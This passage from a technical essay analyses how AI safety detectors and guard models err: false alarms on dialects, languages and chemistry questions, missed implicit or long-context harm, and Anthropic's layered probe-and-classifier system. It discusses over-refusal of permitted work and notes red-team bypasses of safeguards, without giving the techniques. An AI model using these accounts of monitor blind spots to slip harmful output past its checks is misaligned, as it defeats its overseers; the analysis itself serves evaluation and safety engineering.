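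Sabadin and colleagues ran a harder test on open models in 11 languages. Native speakers wrote or checked the test sentences, which are harmless but share wording with hate speech. The sentences include mentions of minority groups, counter-speech, negated insults and ordinary swearing. The English set also has reclaimed slurs, as in "We fought hard for queer rights." The table shows the percentage of these sentences that each detector flagged in six of the languages.

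| Language | Toxicity classifier | Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Qwen3Guard 8B | PolyGuard 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52 | 41 | 26 | 61 |
| French | 42 | 42 | 30 | 63 |
| Mandarin | 62 | 40 | 23 | 61 |
| Portuguese | 58 | 44 | 26 | 64 |
| Arabic | 44 | 43 | 29 | 69 |
| Hindi in Latin script | 58 | 23 | 20 | 57 |

These rates don't measure how often the models flag ordinary text, because every sentence was chosen to resemble hate speech. The guard models were also used outside their purpose, since their developers built them to judge requests to an assistant, and these sentences are odd as requests. Some of the labels are debatable too, since individual French annotators had called 55 percent of the harmless French sentences hateful. Two of the three researchers work for an online-safety company.

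Even so, a detector that flags a quarter of such sentences would be a poor guide for an assistant that helps people respond to abuse. The smaller Qwen3Guard flagged about 65 percent of the counter-speech and 52 percent of the reclaimed slurs. When the researchers also counted its "controversial" class as a flag, it flagged 78 to 85 percent of the harmless sentences in ten of the languages. Both versions of Qwen3Guard failed to flag most of the hateful Hindi sentences, so the low rates for Hindi aren't a sign of fairness.

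General-purpose language models can be worse moderators than dedicated guards. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested both on the same items from public safety benchmarks, half of them harmful. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85 percent of the harmless items. Both it and Mistral 7B flagged a harmless sentence in which someone describes coming out to their parents as hard but freeing. The six general-purpose models averaged a false-alarm rate of 33 percent, and all four dedicated guards had lower rates. Swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", a trivial change to the prompt, reversed a model's more common type of error in four of 12 tests.

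The best recent evidence on dialects comes from filters for image generators. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) had a language model rewrite 2,400 harmless image prompts in each of five English dialects. NSFW-T, an open text classifier, flagged 16 percent of the originals, 32 percent of the African-American English versions and 44 percent of the Chicano English versions. The toxicity score for a description of an unmade bed with a laptop on it rose from 0.07 to 0.69 after the rewrite.

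Unfamiliar spelling doesn't explain the increase. The researchers added random typos to the originals until the altered texts differed from the standard wording as much as the dialect versions did, according to a numerical measure of similarity. The typos changed the false-alarm rate by less than half a percentage point.

The effect varied with the dialect and the detector. NSFW-T's false alarms hardly changed for Indian English and fell for Jamaican English. OpenAI's moderation service flagged only 0.2 percent of the harmless original prompts, and none of the dialects raised that rate noticeably. No native speakers checked the rewritten prompts, so the experiment may partly measure how detectors respond to a language model's imitation of each dialect.

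It is unclear how large the gap is for the guard models that protect chatbots. Sabadin and colleagues compared languages, not English dialects, and Hu did not report results by dialect. Reward models seem to have some of this bias too. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites a study in which reward models were on average 4 percent less accurate on texts in African-American English and often scored those texts lower. Best-of-n sampling with such a model would tend to discard answers in that dialect.

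### Chemistry questions

Dangerous knowledge is harder to detect than insults, because experts and criminals use the same technical terms. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested Anthropic's classifiers for chemical-weapons information on harmless exam questions. They flagged 1.5 percent of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, but 26 percent of those in GPQA, a graduate-level test.

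The researchers think the classifiers didn't understand the harder questions well enough. In their scaling test, larger classifiers generally raised fewer false alarms on both sets at a fixed level of resistance to attacks, which supports this explanation. Real users' questions are easier than those in GPQA. In 1,000 chemistry conversations from a public collection of chats, the base model refused 3.6 percent by itself, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4 percent. That additional 3.4 percent is about nine times the increase in refusals on Anthropic's general traffic.

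Papers on later systems mostly report false alarms on other material, so it is hard to tell how much the false-alarm rate on specialist questions has improved. *HaloGuard 1.0*, which follows Anthropic's approach, reports an average false-alarm rate of 3.5 percent for its larger model. None of its seven benchmarks is a science exam, so a detector could do well on all of them and still flag a quarter of a chemist's questions.

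Anthropic's system only blocks text, so the chemist at least knows that something went wrong. Using the same scores to reweight the model's word choices could do damage that is harder to notice. Neostigmine, a drug for muscle weakness, works by blocking the enzyme acetylcholinesterase, which is also how nerve agents work. If a detector scores the enzyme's name as risky, the steered model may name a different enzyme, giving a fluent but wrong answer that the detector rates as harmless.

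### When harm is rare

If few answers are harmful, most flags will be false even when the detector's false-alarm rate is low. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is harmful, and the detector catches 95 percent of harmful answers and flags 1 percent of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 answers, 100 are harmful, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless answers. Of the 1,094 flags, 95 are right, or about 9 percent.

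In general, if a share π of the answers is harmful, the detection rate is d and the false-alarm rate is f, the share of flags that are right is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

The table gives this share for a detection rate of 95 percent.

| False-alarm rate | 1 answer in 1,000 harmful | 1 in 100 harmful | 1 in 2 harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 49% | 91% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 9% | 49% | 99% |
| 26% | 0.4% | 4% | 79% |

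Often half the examples in a safety benchmark are harmful, as in the last column, and a detector with a 1 percent false alarm rate looks almost perfect on such a benchmark. The same arithmetic makes differences between groups worse. If the detector flags 3 percent of harmless answers in one dialect and everything else stays the same, only 3 percent of its flags on that dialect are correct.

Rarity also changes which detector is best. Hu weighs the two errors with the formula

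cost = (1 − π) · false-alarm rate + π · λ · miss rate

where λ is here the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm. OLMo 2 7B had a false-alarm rate of 9.8 percent and missed 54 percent of the harmful items. Gemma 2 9B had 27 percent false alarms and missed 7.5 percent. With one harmful item in 1,000, Gemma is the better choice only if a miss costs more than about 370 times as much as a false alarm. For instructions for a chemical weapon that is plausible, but for a rude word it isn't.

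### Better data, larger detectors and other thresholds

Better training data is the remedy with the strongest evidence. Kim and colleagues trained a small classifier on standard English alone, and its false-alarm rates on the dialects differed from the standard rate by 11.5 percentage points on average. Splitting the same amount of training data equally among the six varieties eliminated the gap, and even 1 percent of dialect examples reduced it to about 0.1 points. The improvement would probably be smaller in real use. The training and test prompts came from the same sources, and the balanced classifier was right almost every time, which no detector manages on real conversations.

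Harmless training examples matter as much as harmful ones. An early design of HaloGuard added translations of harmful prompts only, and the detector then flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. It associated Chinese script with danger, as older classifiers had done with the word "gay". The developers now translate each harmful prompt and its harmless counterpart. Sharma and colleagues likewise generated training examples from a list of permitted topics, such as school chemistry and common medicines. Without these examples, the classifiers stopped far fewer attacks at the same limits on false alarms. In preliminary tests, adding topics that an earlier version had wrongly refused also reduced false alarms.

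Larger detectors help in some languages. Sabadin and colleagues measured how often each detector ranks a hateful sentence above a harmless lookalike, where 0.5 is chance. In nine languages, the average rose from 0.65 for the smaller Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for the larger one. In Arabic it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi written in Latin script it stayed at 0.54. A larger detector doesn't necessarily raise fewer false alarms either. PolyGuard is nearly as large as the bigger Qwen3Guard and ranks sentences about as well, but it flagged more than twice as many harmless English sentences.

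Letting a detector reason before its verdict can also reduce false alarms, though it may miss more. In Hu's tests, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that wrote out its reasoning first had a false alarm rate of 17 percent instead of 85, but its miss rate rose from 8 to 21 percent. This method is fast enough for checking a finished answer but far too slow for scoring every candidate token.

Moving the threshold is the simplest remedy, but also the weakest. *How AI Fails* (2025) argues that a biased detector silences one group more than another at any threshold, even one that looks neutral, such as 0.5. Setting a separate threshold for each group can equalise the false-alarm rates. This is practical for languages, because software can usually identify the language of a text, but harder for dialects, where a system would have to guess who is writing. Equal rates also don't make the decisions better.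 In Sabadin and colleagues' test, the toxicity classifier typically gave harmless sentences a score of 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. Separate thresholds could correct that difference, but the classifier's ranking of sentences was close to chance in both languages.

Calibration has similar limits. Hu found that all six general-purpose models were overconfident. A single correction per model cut the gap between confidence and accuracy to between a third and a sixth of its original size, but changed none of the models' decisions at the usual threshold. The same kind of correction would change the text produced by reweighting, because reweighting depends on the size of the differences between scores, which an overconfident detector exaggerates. The effect would be much like lowering the steering strength. The model would write "Muslim" more often, but it would also write more of the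 insults that the detector had rightly suppressed.

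## Harms the detector does not register

Detectors also pass harmful text as safe. Raising the steering strength doesn't correct this, because steering can act only on differences between the detector's scores.

### Why steering can't repair a miss

Suppose a base model continues "People from the next village are" with "friendly" (probability 0.50), "unreliable" (0.30) or "idiots" (0.20). A detector trained on insults gives "friendly" and "unreliable" a safety score of 0.95 and "idiots" 0.20. Under the exponential rule at a steering strength of 5, "idiots" falls to about 0.6 percent, but the stereotype "unreliable" rises from 30 to 37 percent. Raising the strength further hardly changes this result, because the rule multiplies the probabilities of "friendly" and "unreliable" by the same factor, so their odds stay at 5 to 3.

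The other rules have the same problem. A filter passes both words, and best-of-n picks at random between answers with equal scores. DExperts multiplies each probability by a ratio from its two small models, and the ratio is 1 wherever those models agree.

For the exponential rule, a short formula covers every case. Let H be 1 for a harmful candidate and 0 for a harmless one, let V be the detector's safety score, and let λ be the steering strength. As λ rises, the average harm changes at the rate

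d(average H) / dλ = Cov(H, V)

where the covariance uses the steered probabilities. Harm falls only while harmful candidates score lower, on average, than harmless ones. If all the scores are equal, the covariance is zero and nothing changes. If the detector rates polite slander as safer than a blunt but fair complaint, stronger steering produces more harm.

A detector that misses a harm at its threshold may still score it as riskier than harmless text. If a stereotype has a risk score of 0.30 and a harmless sentence 0.05, both pass a threshold of 0.5, but reweighting and best-of-n still favour the harmless sentence.

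### Harm in polite words

Most measurements of implied prejudice use ToxiGen, whose 274,000 statements include hateful ones that mostly avoid slurs and swearing. In their 2024 audit of commercial services, Hartmann and colleagues found that Perspective missed 21 percent of the hateful texts in Civil Comments, where hate is mostly explicit, and 75 percent of those in ToxiGen. OpenAI's service missed the fewest in ToxiGen, 33 percent, but it missed 53 percent of a set of human-written posts that imply stereotypes, about as many as Perspective.

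Many of Perspective's misses came from its high threshold. Given one hateful and one harmless ToxiGen statement, Perspective scored the hateful one higher about 83 percent of the time. It flagged only 1.2 percent of the harmless statements, so an operator could have lowered the threshold considerably.

Small guard models can do very badly at detecting implicit hate. *HatePrototypes* (Proskurina, Carpentier and Velcin, 2025) reports that the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 was 53 and 52 percent accurate on two datasets of implicit hate. About 68 percent of the posts in the second dataset are hateful, so flagging every post would have been more accurate on that dataset.

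The researchers then classified posts by the model's internal activations instead of its verdict. They averaged the activations for 500 hateful and 500 harmless training posts separately, and gave each new post the label of the closer average. Accuracy rose to 64 and 74 percent on the two datasets, so the activations contained information that the verdict didn't reflect. But 64 percent is still no better than never flagging anything, because only about 35 percent of the posts in that dataset are hateful.

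Steering with an imperfect detector can still reduce implied harm. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) reports a test of RAD, whose reward model was trained on Jigsaw's comments, on the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. Steering lowered the toxicity probability on RealToxicityPrompts from 56 to 28 percent, as scored by a different classifier trained on ToxiGen to detect implicit toxicity. Some of that reduction is probably in explicit insults, since the prompts elicit both explicit and implicit toxicity and the classifier may flag both.

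### The DExperts replication of 2026

Surana and colleagues tested DExperts on explicit and implicit toxicity, using the 117-million-parameter GPT-2 Small. With steering, the share of RealToxicityPrompts continuations that Perspective scored as toxic fell from 4.2 percent to zero. On ToxiGen prompts, 98.5 percent of the steered continuations passed. The failures included stereotypes presented as statistics, coded language and backhanded compliments. The researchers attribute these failures to the anti-expert, which had learned mainly from openly toxic comments.

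The difference of 1.5 percentage points is hard to interpret. Surana and colleagues ran only the steered model on ToxiGen, so the result doesn't show how much steering helped there. The ToxiGen continuations could also run to 30 tokens instead of 20, which gave each one more chances to fail.

Using Perspective as the grader is a bigger problem. If it caught only a quarter of the implicit hate, as in the audit, and all its flags were correct, the true failure rate would be about 6 percent. But if it also flagged 1.2 percent of the harmless continuations, most of its flags would be false alarms, and the true rate would be about 1.3 percent. The gap between explicit and implicit toxicity may therefore be much larger than reported, but the experiment can't establish that, and human ratings of a sample would have helped.

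Steering slowed generation from 0.2 to 2.0 seconds per continuation. DExperts runs three models of the same size, which should take about three times the arithmetic of running one. Much of the tenfold slowdown therefore probably comes from the implementation. On ToxiGen prompts, the average time rose to 3.2 seconds. Surana and colleagues interpret this as extra effort on difficult prompts, but DExperts does the same computation for every token. Generating 30 tokens instead of 20 would by itself raise the time to about 3.0 seconds.

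GPT-2 Small dates from 2019 and has no safety training. A current assistant might decline to continue a list of stereotypes, or continue it much more fluently, so the 100 percent and 98.5 percent figures provide little evidence about steering such a model.

### Harm outside the detector's categories

If a user asks for a fake five-star review of a café, the result will be cheerful and polite. The review deceives customers, but it contains nothing that a detector for threats, slurs and sexual content is designed to flag.

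In *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on rules that most category lists leave out. They extracted the rules from 17 regulatory sources on AI from 13 jurisdictions, then generated requests and answers in 13 language settings, some breaking and some following each rule. Llama Guard 4 and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard each missed 97 percent of the violations in the answers. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a guard model that takes a written policy as part of its input, missed 56 percent and flagged almost no harmless answers.

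That comparison favours gpt-oss-safeguard, because the researchers supplied the relevant rule with each answer. In ordinary use, the operator doesn't know which rule an answer will break and would have to supply the whole policy. Some of the rules also concern the duties of AI developers, so not every missed violation would harm a reader. Human annotators agreed 82 percent of the time with the labels, which language models had assigned.

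Missing categories explain only part of the result. Qwen3Guard missed 56 percent of the requests that stated the forbidden aim plainly. When the researchers rewrote the requests as professional or bureaucratic enquiries under the same rules, it missed 96 percent.

A low miss rate alone can also mislead. The smallest Llama Guard 3 missed 55 percent of the violations in the answers, far fewer than the larger versions, but it also flagged 45 percent of the harmless answers, so it did about as well as random guessing.

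### Harm that depends on facts or on the reader

A detector that scores only the wording must give a sentence the same score in every situation, even when its harm depends on the situation. "Take two tablets every four hours" is correct for one medicine and an overdose for another. "The party is at 12 Mill Lane on Saturday" helps a guest but may endanger the host if the reader is a stalker.

*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested detectors on 1,100 high-risk medical questions and 1,000 harmless clinical ones. OpenAI's moderation service missed 54 percent of the high-risk questions and flagged 0.2 percent of the harmless ones. Three small guard models missed between 1.4 and 2.5 percent of the high-risk questions but flagged between 3.8 and 7.4 percent of the harmless ones. One of the three was the smallest Llama Guard 3, which did poorly on implicit hate. A detector's miss rate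 therefore depends on the kind of text, and an operator can't assume it will hold for another subject.

These figures are for questions. Answers are harder to judge because a wrong dose looks just like a right one, while a question about how to misuse a drug usually reveals its purpose. The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) describes guard models built for such cases, with separate training on medical rules, on numerical reasoning and on locating the dangerous sentence in an answer. On a benchmark with 11 kinds of medical risk, the three models had average F1 scores of 82.3, 82.4 and 87.4 percent, the highest from a model with 27 billion parameters. These scores don't give a miss rate, but they suggest that specialist training and a large model still leave many errors, and running a model of that size on every candidate token would take a lot of compute.

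### Harm that appears only across many answers

Suppose a model writes 1,000 stories about a surgeon, and the surgeon is a man in 950 of them. No single story is objectionable, so a detector that scores one story at a time will miss the pattern however accurate it is. IBM's library of detectors, which Achintalwar and colleagues describe, includes one for pronouns that could refer to either of two people, such as a chief executive and an assistant. It also works on one text at a time, so it doesn't count how often the assistant is a man or a woman.

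Steering could correct the pattern with a target for the whole set of stories instead of a harm score. If the operator wants women to be half of the surgeons, the program has to multiply the odds of a woman by 19. The KL divergence from the base model is then

0.5 · log(0.5 / 0.05) + 0.5 · log(0.5 / 0.95) ≈ 0.83

per story. This requires only a classifier that identifies the surgeon's gender, but the operator has to think of the pattern beforehand and decide what the right share is. It could be half, or the share of women among working surgeons.

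### Unfamiliar languages and styles

A detector trained mainly on English may give similar scores to a threat in Hausa and a friendly weather report in Hausa. Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *UbuntuGuard* with conversations in ten African languages. They started from questions written by experts, such as health workers and lawyers, in six African countries. Language models then wrote a policy for each question and conversations that follow or break that policy. Google Translate produced the versions in other languages. The table shows F1 scores in percent.

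| Detector | Policy and conversation in English | Only the conversation in an African language | Both in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50 | 45 | 38 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 64 | 30 | 42 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 58 | 61 | 61 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97 | 85 | 78 |

The first two detectors already scored poorly in English, probably because the local policies cover matters outside their fixed categories. The fall from 97 to 78 for gpt-oss-safeguard is a better measure of the effect of language, because that model can apply a policy it is given. But the test used machine translations, which lack the idioms and mixing of languages found in what people write in Hausa or Zulu.

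Probes may be even more sensitive to language. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, compared how harmful prompts shift a base model's activations in English, Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. For each language, they subtracted the average activations for safe prompts from those for harmful ones. If r_en is the resulting direction in English and r the direction in another language, the share of the English signal that remains is

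(r_en · r) / (r_en · r_en)

At the layer reported in most detail, this share was below 10 percent in 11 of 12 combinations of language and base model. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at about 27 percent. In several combinations the share was negative, meaning that harmful prompts moved slightly toward the English "safe" side.

A steering method with an English-trained probe could therefore score safe and harmful Hausa words almost equally and leave the base model's choice unchanged. But the evidence is indirect, because the share isn't a miss rate. Probes at some other layers gave harmful Amharic prompts higher risk scores, and a probe trained on Hausa examples might work well.

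Developers can cover more languages without collecting data in each one. *CREST* (2025) describes a classifier for 100 languages that was trained on only 13. Its developers grouped related languages, picked one or two from each group that had plentiful data, and translated the training examples into those.

Even in English, the style of a text can cause a detector to miss harm. Detectors that IBM researchers trained on sources such as news headlines and social media posts did worse on long answers, and on the intricate, evasive answers of highly aligned models such as Llama 2. Some users also word their requests to avoid detection, so a detector in a public service will probably miss more harm than tests on ordinary text suggest.

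### Long texts

A short harmful passage is harder to detect in a long harmless document than by itself. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) surrounded short safe and harmful samples from 17 benchmarks with harmless Wikipedia passages. For five of the tested detectors, the table shows the percentage of harmful samples each one missed. Both Qwen3Guard models ran in strict mode.

| Detector | About 250 words | 1,000 words | 4,000 words | 32,000 words |
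|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 34 | 62 | 74 | 86 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 12 | 15 | 20 | 67 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream 8B | 15 | 20 | 31 | 82 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 8 | 11 | 13 | 50 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 16 | 18 | 19 | 31 |

Across all 15 detector settings in the study, the average miss rate was 50 percentage points higher for the longest texts than for the shortest. False alarms hardly changed on average.

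The detectors miss the harmful sample mainly because the harmless text around it dilutes it. When copies of the harmful sample filled the whole text, the share of texts that the detectors missed rose by only 18 percentage points. In six detectors, attention to the harmful sample, meaning the weight the model gives it, fell to between a third and a fifth of its original value as the harmless text grew. The gap between the model's scores for "unsafe" and "safe" shrank as well.

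Halving every difference between candidates' scores has the same effect on reweighting as halving the steering strength. Steering could therefore weaken steadily as that gap shrinks over a long answer, even though the setting never changes.

Checking a long text in pieces of 64 to 512 words, and flagging the whole text if any piece is flagged, reverses much of the loss. When the size of the pieces was adjusted to the text's length, this method raised the average F1 of six detectors from 65 to 82 percent. Detectors that already handled long texts well gained almost nothing. As with streaming detectors, more checks also create more chances for false alarms.

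Reasoning models make this problem more common because they write thousands of tokens before they answer. *ReasoningShield* (2025) found that moderation tools trained on questions and answers struggle with written-out reasoning. Chen and colleagues lengthened that paper's test samples with Wikipedia text, and checking the text in pieces raised the average F1 on these longer samples from 54 to 76 percent. Real reasoning stays closer to one subject than the padded samples do, and its harmful parts may be spread over many sentences, so length could affect detection differently.

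### Wider rules, retrieved facts and context

Adding categories helps with harms that somebody can write down. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports few misses with its finely divided policy, but those results come from benchmarks of familiar harms. A wider definition can also cause more false alarms. On the bureaucratic requests in *BabelSafe*, the researchers' own 7-billion-parameter guard missed 3 percent of violations but flagged 19 percent of the harmless requests, while gpt-oss-safeguard missed 28 percent of violations and flagged almost none of the harmless requests.

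To detect false statements, the system needs facts to compare them with. IBM's library has a detector for claims that the supplied source text doesn't support. An operator could retrieve the leaflet for a medicine and use this detector to check a stated dose against it. The method fails if the source is wrong or concerns another medicine. It also can't judge a claim before the model has written it, so it can't check "Take two tablets every" until the next word appears. It therefore works better at the end of each sentence than at every token.

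Context can distinguish the party guest from the stalker only if the conversation reveals who is asking. Adding context also makes the input longer, which brings back dilution. When Chen and colleagues removed everything except the harmful sample, six detectors caught 70 percent of the samples, up from 48 percent. When they instead kept an equal amount of random surrounding text, the figure fell to 24 percent. An operator should therefore add the few facts that bear on the answer and leave out the rest of the history.

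### Several detectors together

Suppose a system flags a text if either of two detectors does. If their miss rates are m₁ and m₂, the combined miss rate lies between

max(0, m₁ + m₂ − 1) and min(m₁, m₂)

and the false-alarm rate can be as high as the sum of the two. On the medical questions, the smallest Llama Guard 3 missed 1.4 percent and OpenAI's service 54 percent. Together they would miss at most 1.4 percent, and the best possible improvement is 1.4 points. The gain is larger when each detector covers a harm that the other ignores. IBM's separate detectors for implicit hate, for less obvious physical danger and for unsupported claims follow this approach.

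In the village example, a second detector for stereotypes could give different scores to the two words that the first detector scored equally. If it gives "friendly" a safety score of 0.9 and the other two words 0.3, and the program applies it at the same strength of 5, the probability of "unreliable" falls from 37 to about 3 percent.

A system can also miss a harm by averaging the scores of several detectors. If one of ten detectors gives a text a risk of 0.9 and the others give it 0.05, the average is 0.135, well below a threshold of 0.5. Taking the highest score would catch the text, but it would also let any one detector raise a false alarm. If each of the ten detectors independently flags 1 percent of harmless texts, the system would flag nearly 10 percent of them.

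## Stopping, escalating and steering only on alarm in current systems

A system can leave the base model alone until its detector's score crosses a threshold, instead of applying the score to every token. It can then stop the answer, pass it to a stronger detector or start steering. The production systems that developers have described in most detail work this way.

### Many small changes or one refusal

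Suppose a detector's errors make a steered model change one harmless token in 100. If the changes are independent, only 0.99^500, or 0.7 percent, of 500-token answers match what the base model would have written. A system that only stops answers, and wrongly stops one in 2,000, leaves 99.95 percent of them unchanged but withholds the rest entirely.

Whether steering is worse than stopping depends on what the steering changes do. Most swap a word for a near equivalent. But if one change in 1,000 introduces a factual error, such as the wrong enzyme in a chemistry answer, then 0.5 percent of the steered answers contain an error, ten times the share that the stopping system loses.

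A refusal also leaves a record, because the operator can log the conversation and the score, and people can check whether the detector was right. If the detector wrongly stops one harmless answer in 2,000, a million harmless answers produce 500 refusals, which one person could read in a few days. The steered system would make five million changes in the same answers, and a reviewer would need to know what the base model would have written instead to judge any of them. Users who get a refusal can rephrase, complain or go elsewhere, but they have no reason to appeal a slightly altered answer.

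A system that stops only when a detector's score crosses a threshold still outputs harmful text that scores just below it, unchanged. Each false alarm also denies the user a whole answer, and repeated checks make false alarms more likely. Much of the recent engineering work tries to make false alarms rarer or less disruptive.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

The best-documented production case is from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a written set of rules that Anthropic uses to generate the training data. For example, it allows help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemical weapons.

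Anthropic's earlier design had one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer. The new design has a single "exchange classifier" that judges them together, as Llama Guard does, so that it can use the question to interpret an ambiguous answer. It scores the prompt first and then rescores the conversation as the answer grows, a batch of tokens at a time. It uses 50 percent more compute than the earlier pair because a larger model now processes the answers.

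To bring the cost down, the researchers put a cheap detector in front of the expensive one. A linear probe on the base model's activations scores every exchange. If its score crosses a threshold, the exchange goes to a separate classifier, fine-tuned from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores:

z = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

Each z is a score s expressed as log-odds, log(s / (1 − s)). Suppose the probe gives a pharmacology question a risk of 0.80 and the classifier gives it 0.05. The log-odds are 1.39 and −2.94, and their weighted sum is −0.56, which corresponds to a risk of 0.36. With a threshold of 0.5, the system would answer the question without telling the user that the probe had raised an alarm.

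In a month of real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5 percent of queries and the system flagged 0.05 percent for refusal, or about one in every 110 escalations. If the probe had refused queries on its own at the same threshold, it would have turned away about 5.5 percent of them. Because the second stage checked the escalated queries, most of the probe's false alarms used extra computation but did not lead to a refusal.

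The second classifier can't catch a harmful exchange that the probe misses, because it never receives that exchange. If the probe escalated 98 percent of harmful exchanges and the second classifier stopped 95 percent of those, the system would stop about 93 percent overall. The probe's threshold therefore has to be low, which is practical because escalation takes little compute.

The combination also helps because the two detectors make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier adversarial testing, the Haiku classifier's scores were less correlated with the probe's than with those of a second, smaller classifier. Averaging the probe's scores with the Haiku classifier's let through fewer harmful answers than using either alone, and the gain was larger than from averaging the two classifiers' scores.

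### Training a probe that can stop an answer

The probe is trained on labels for whole exchanges, just as FUDGE is trained on labels for whole texts. With ordinary training, it would therefore give a score of about 0.5 to an innocent opening that appears equally often in harmful and harmless exchanges.

The researchers changed the training in two ways. They averaged the probe's log-odds over 16 tokens, so that one odd token could not raise an alarm. They also gave the positions in an exchange unequal weight in the training loss:

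w_t = exp(z_t / τ) / Σ exp(z_k / τ)

Here z_t is the averaged log-odds at position t, the sum runs over all positions, and τ, which they set to 1, controls how unequal the weights are. Suppose a harmless exchange has 100 positions, 99 with a score of −3 and one with a score of 3. That one position gets about 80 percent of the weight, compared with 1 percent under equal weights, so training concentrates on removing the false alarm. In a harmful exchange, the innocent opening gets almost no weight once the probe scores it as safe, and training concentrates on the passage where the harm appears. The probe therefore learns to detect harm that is already there, as Qwen3Guard-Stream does.

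Removing either change made the probe worse, as did using activations from fewer of the base model's layers. The full version uses activations from every layer and still needs little computation. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the paper estimates that such a probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

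### What it costs and how often it refuses

The paper compares four designs. In the table, a "high-risk gap" is a technique that hired testers used to get detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Design | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | Queries refused | High-risk gaps found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
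| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

Simple arithmetic explains most of the savings. If screening an exchange costs c₁, the second stage costs c₂, and a share e of the traffic reaches it, the average cost is

c₁ + e · c₂

In the third design, the first classifier uses about a third as much compute as the second and escalates about 10 percent of traffic, so the total is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute of running the second classifier on everything. A probe uses almost no compute and escalates 5.5 percent of traffic, for a total of about 0.055. The ratio of the two totals is 7.9, which is consistent with the reduction of about eight times that the paper reports.

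Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that guarding Claude Opus 4 with the new system would add about 1 percent to the base model's computation. The first version, from 2025, added 23.7 percent and raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic describes the fall from 0.38 to 0.05 percent with the new system as an 87 percent drop. However, the table shows that a later version of the two-classifier design already refused only 0.073 percent, so the new system cut refusals by about a third compared with that version. It refuses slightly more than the two designs that came between, and its clear advantage over them is that it needs less computation.

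The paper defines the 0.05 percent figure as the share of all queries that the system flagged, rightly or wrongly, while Anthropic's summary presents it as the refusal rate on harmless queries. Because nearly all queries are harmless, the false-alarm rate can't be much above 0.05 percent, but the figure doesn't show how many of the flags were correct. It comes from a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025, which normally means that the system scored real traffic without acting on it, so users had no refusals to react to.

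The average refusal rate over all traffic is also a poor guide to the rate for chemists, whom the 2025 system blocked about nine times as often as other users. If that ratio still held, the new system would refuse about one chemistry conversation in 220. In offline tests, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, which is a reason not to let the probe alone trigger refusals.

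The evidence on missed harm is weaker than the number of attempts suggests, because the testers found so few gaps. At the earlier design's rate, about 3.7 gaps would be expected in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12 percent chance of finding one or none. The three newer designs together had 8 gaps in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the old rate. Judging question and answer together probably helped, although the questions and the testers' rewards also changed between rounds. There is too little data to establish that the final design is safer than the two before it.

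### Handing the question to a weaker model

A system can pass a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the system used the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 to answer certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and copying Fable 5, as described in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). A false alarm then reduces the quality of the reply only by the difference between the two models, which may be nothing for a routine question about enzymes but most of the answer for a hard research problem.

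According to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026), early data showed that at least 95 percent of sessions ran entirely on Fable 5, so up to 5 percent involved at least one handover. If a typical session had 20 exchanges, each with the same independent chance of triggering a handover, that chance would be up to 0.26 percent. This upper limit is about five times the refusal rate of Constitutional Classifiers++.

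Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company deliberately sets its cybersecurity classifiers to trigger on some requests that are probably harmless, and that it made this "safety margin" larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. The margin guards against errors in the score. For example, if dangerous requests should score at least 0.6 and the detector can be wrong by up to 0.2, a threshold of 0.4 catches all of them, but it also catches every harmless request that scores between 0.4 and 0.6.

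Fixing a missed attack can make a detector flag even more harmless requests. Later in June, after Amazon researchers reported a way to bypass the cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The company says the new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. When this happens, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8.

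Anthropic later loosened its safeguards in biology. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 percent to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology that could serve both medicine and weapons. The company may also have decided to tolerate more risk, so the cut doesn't show that 85 percent of the blocks were mistakes. An operator can count blocks, and decide that there are too many, only if each one leaves a record.

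### Hidden restrictions on Fable 5

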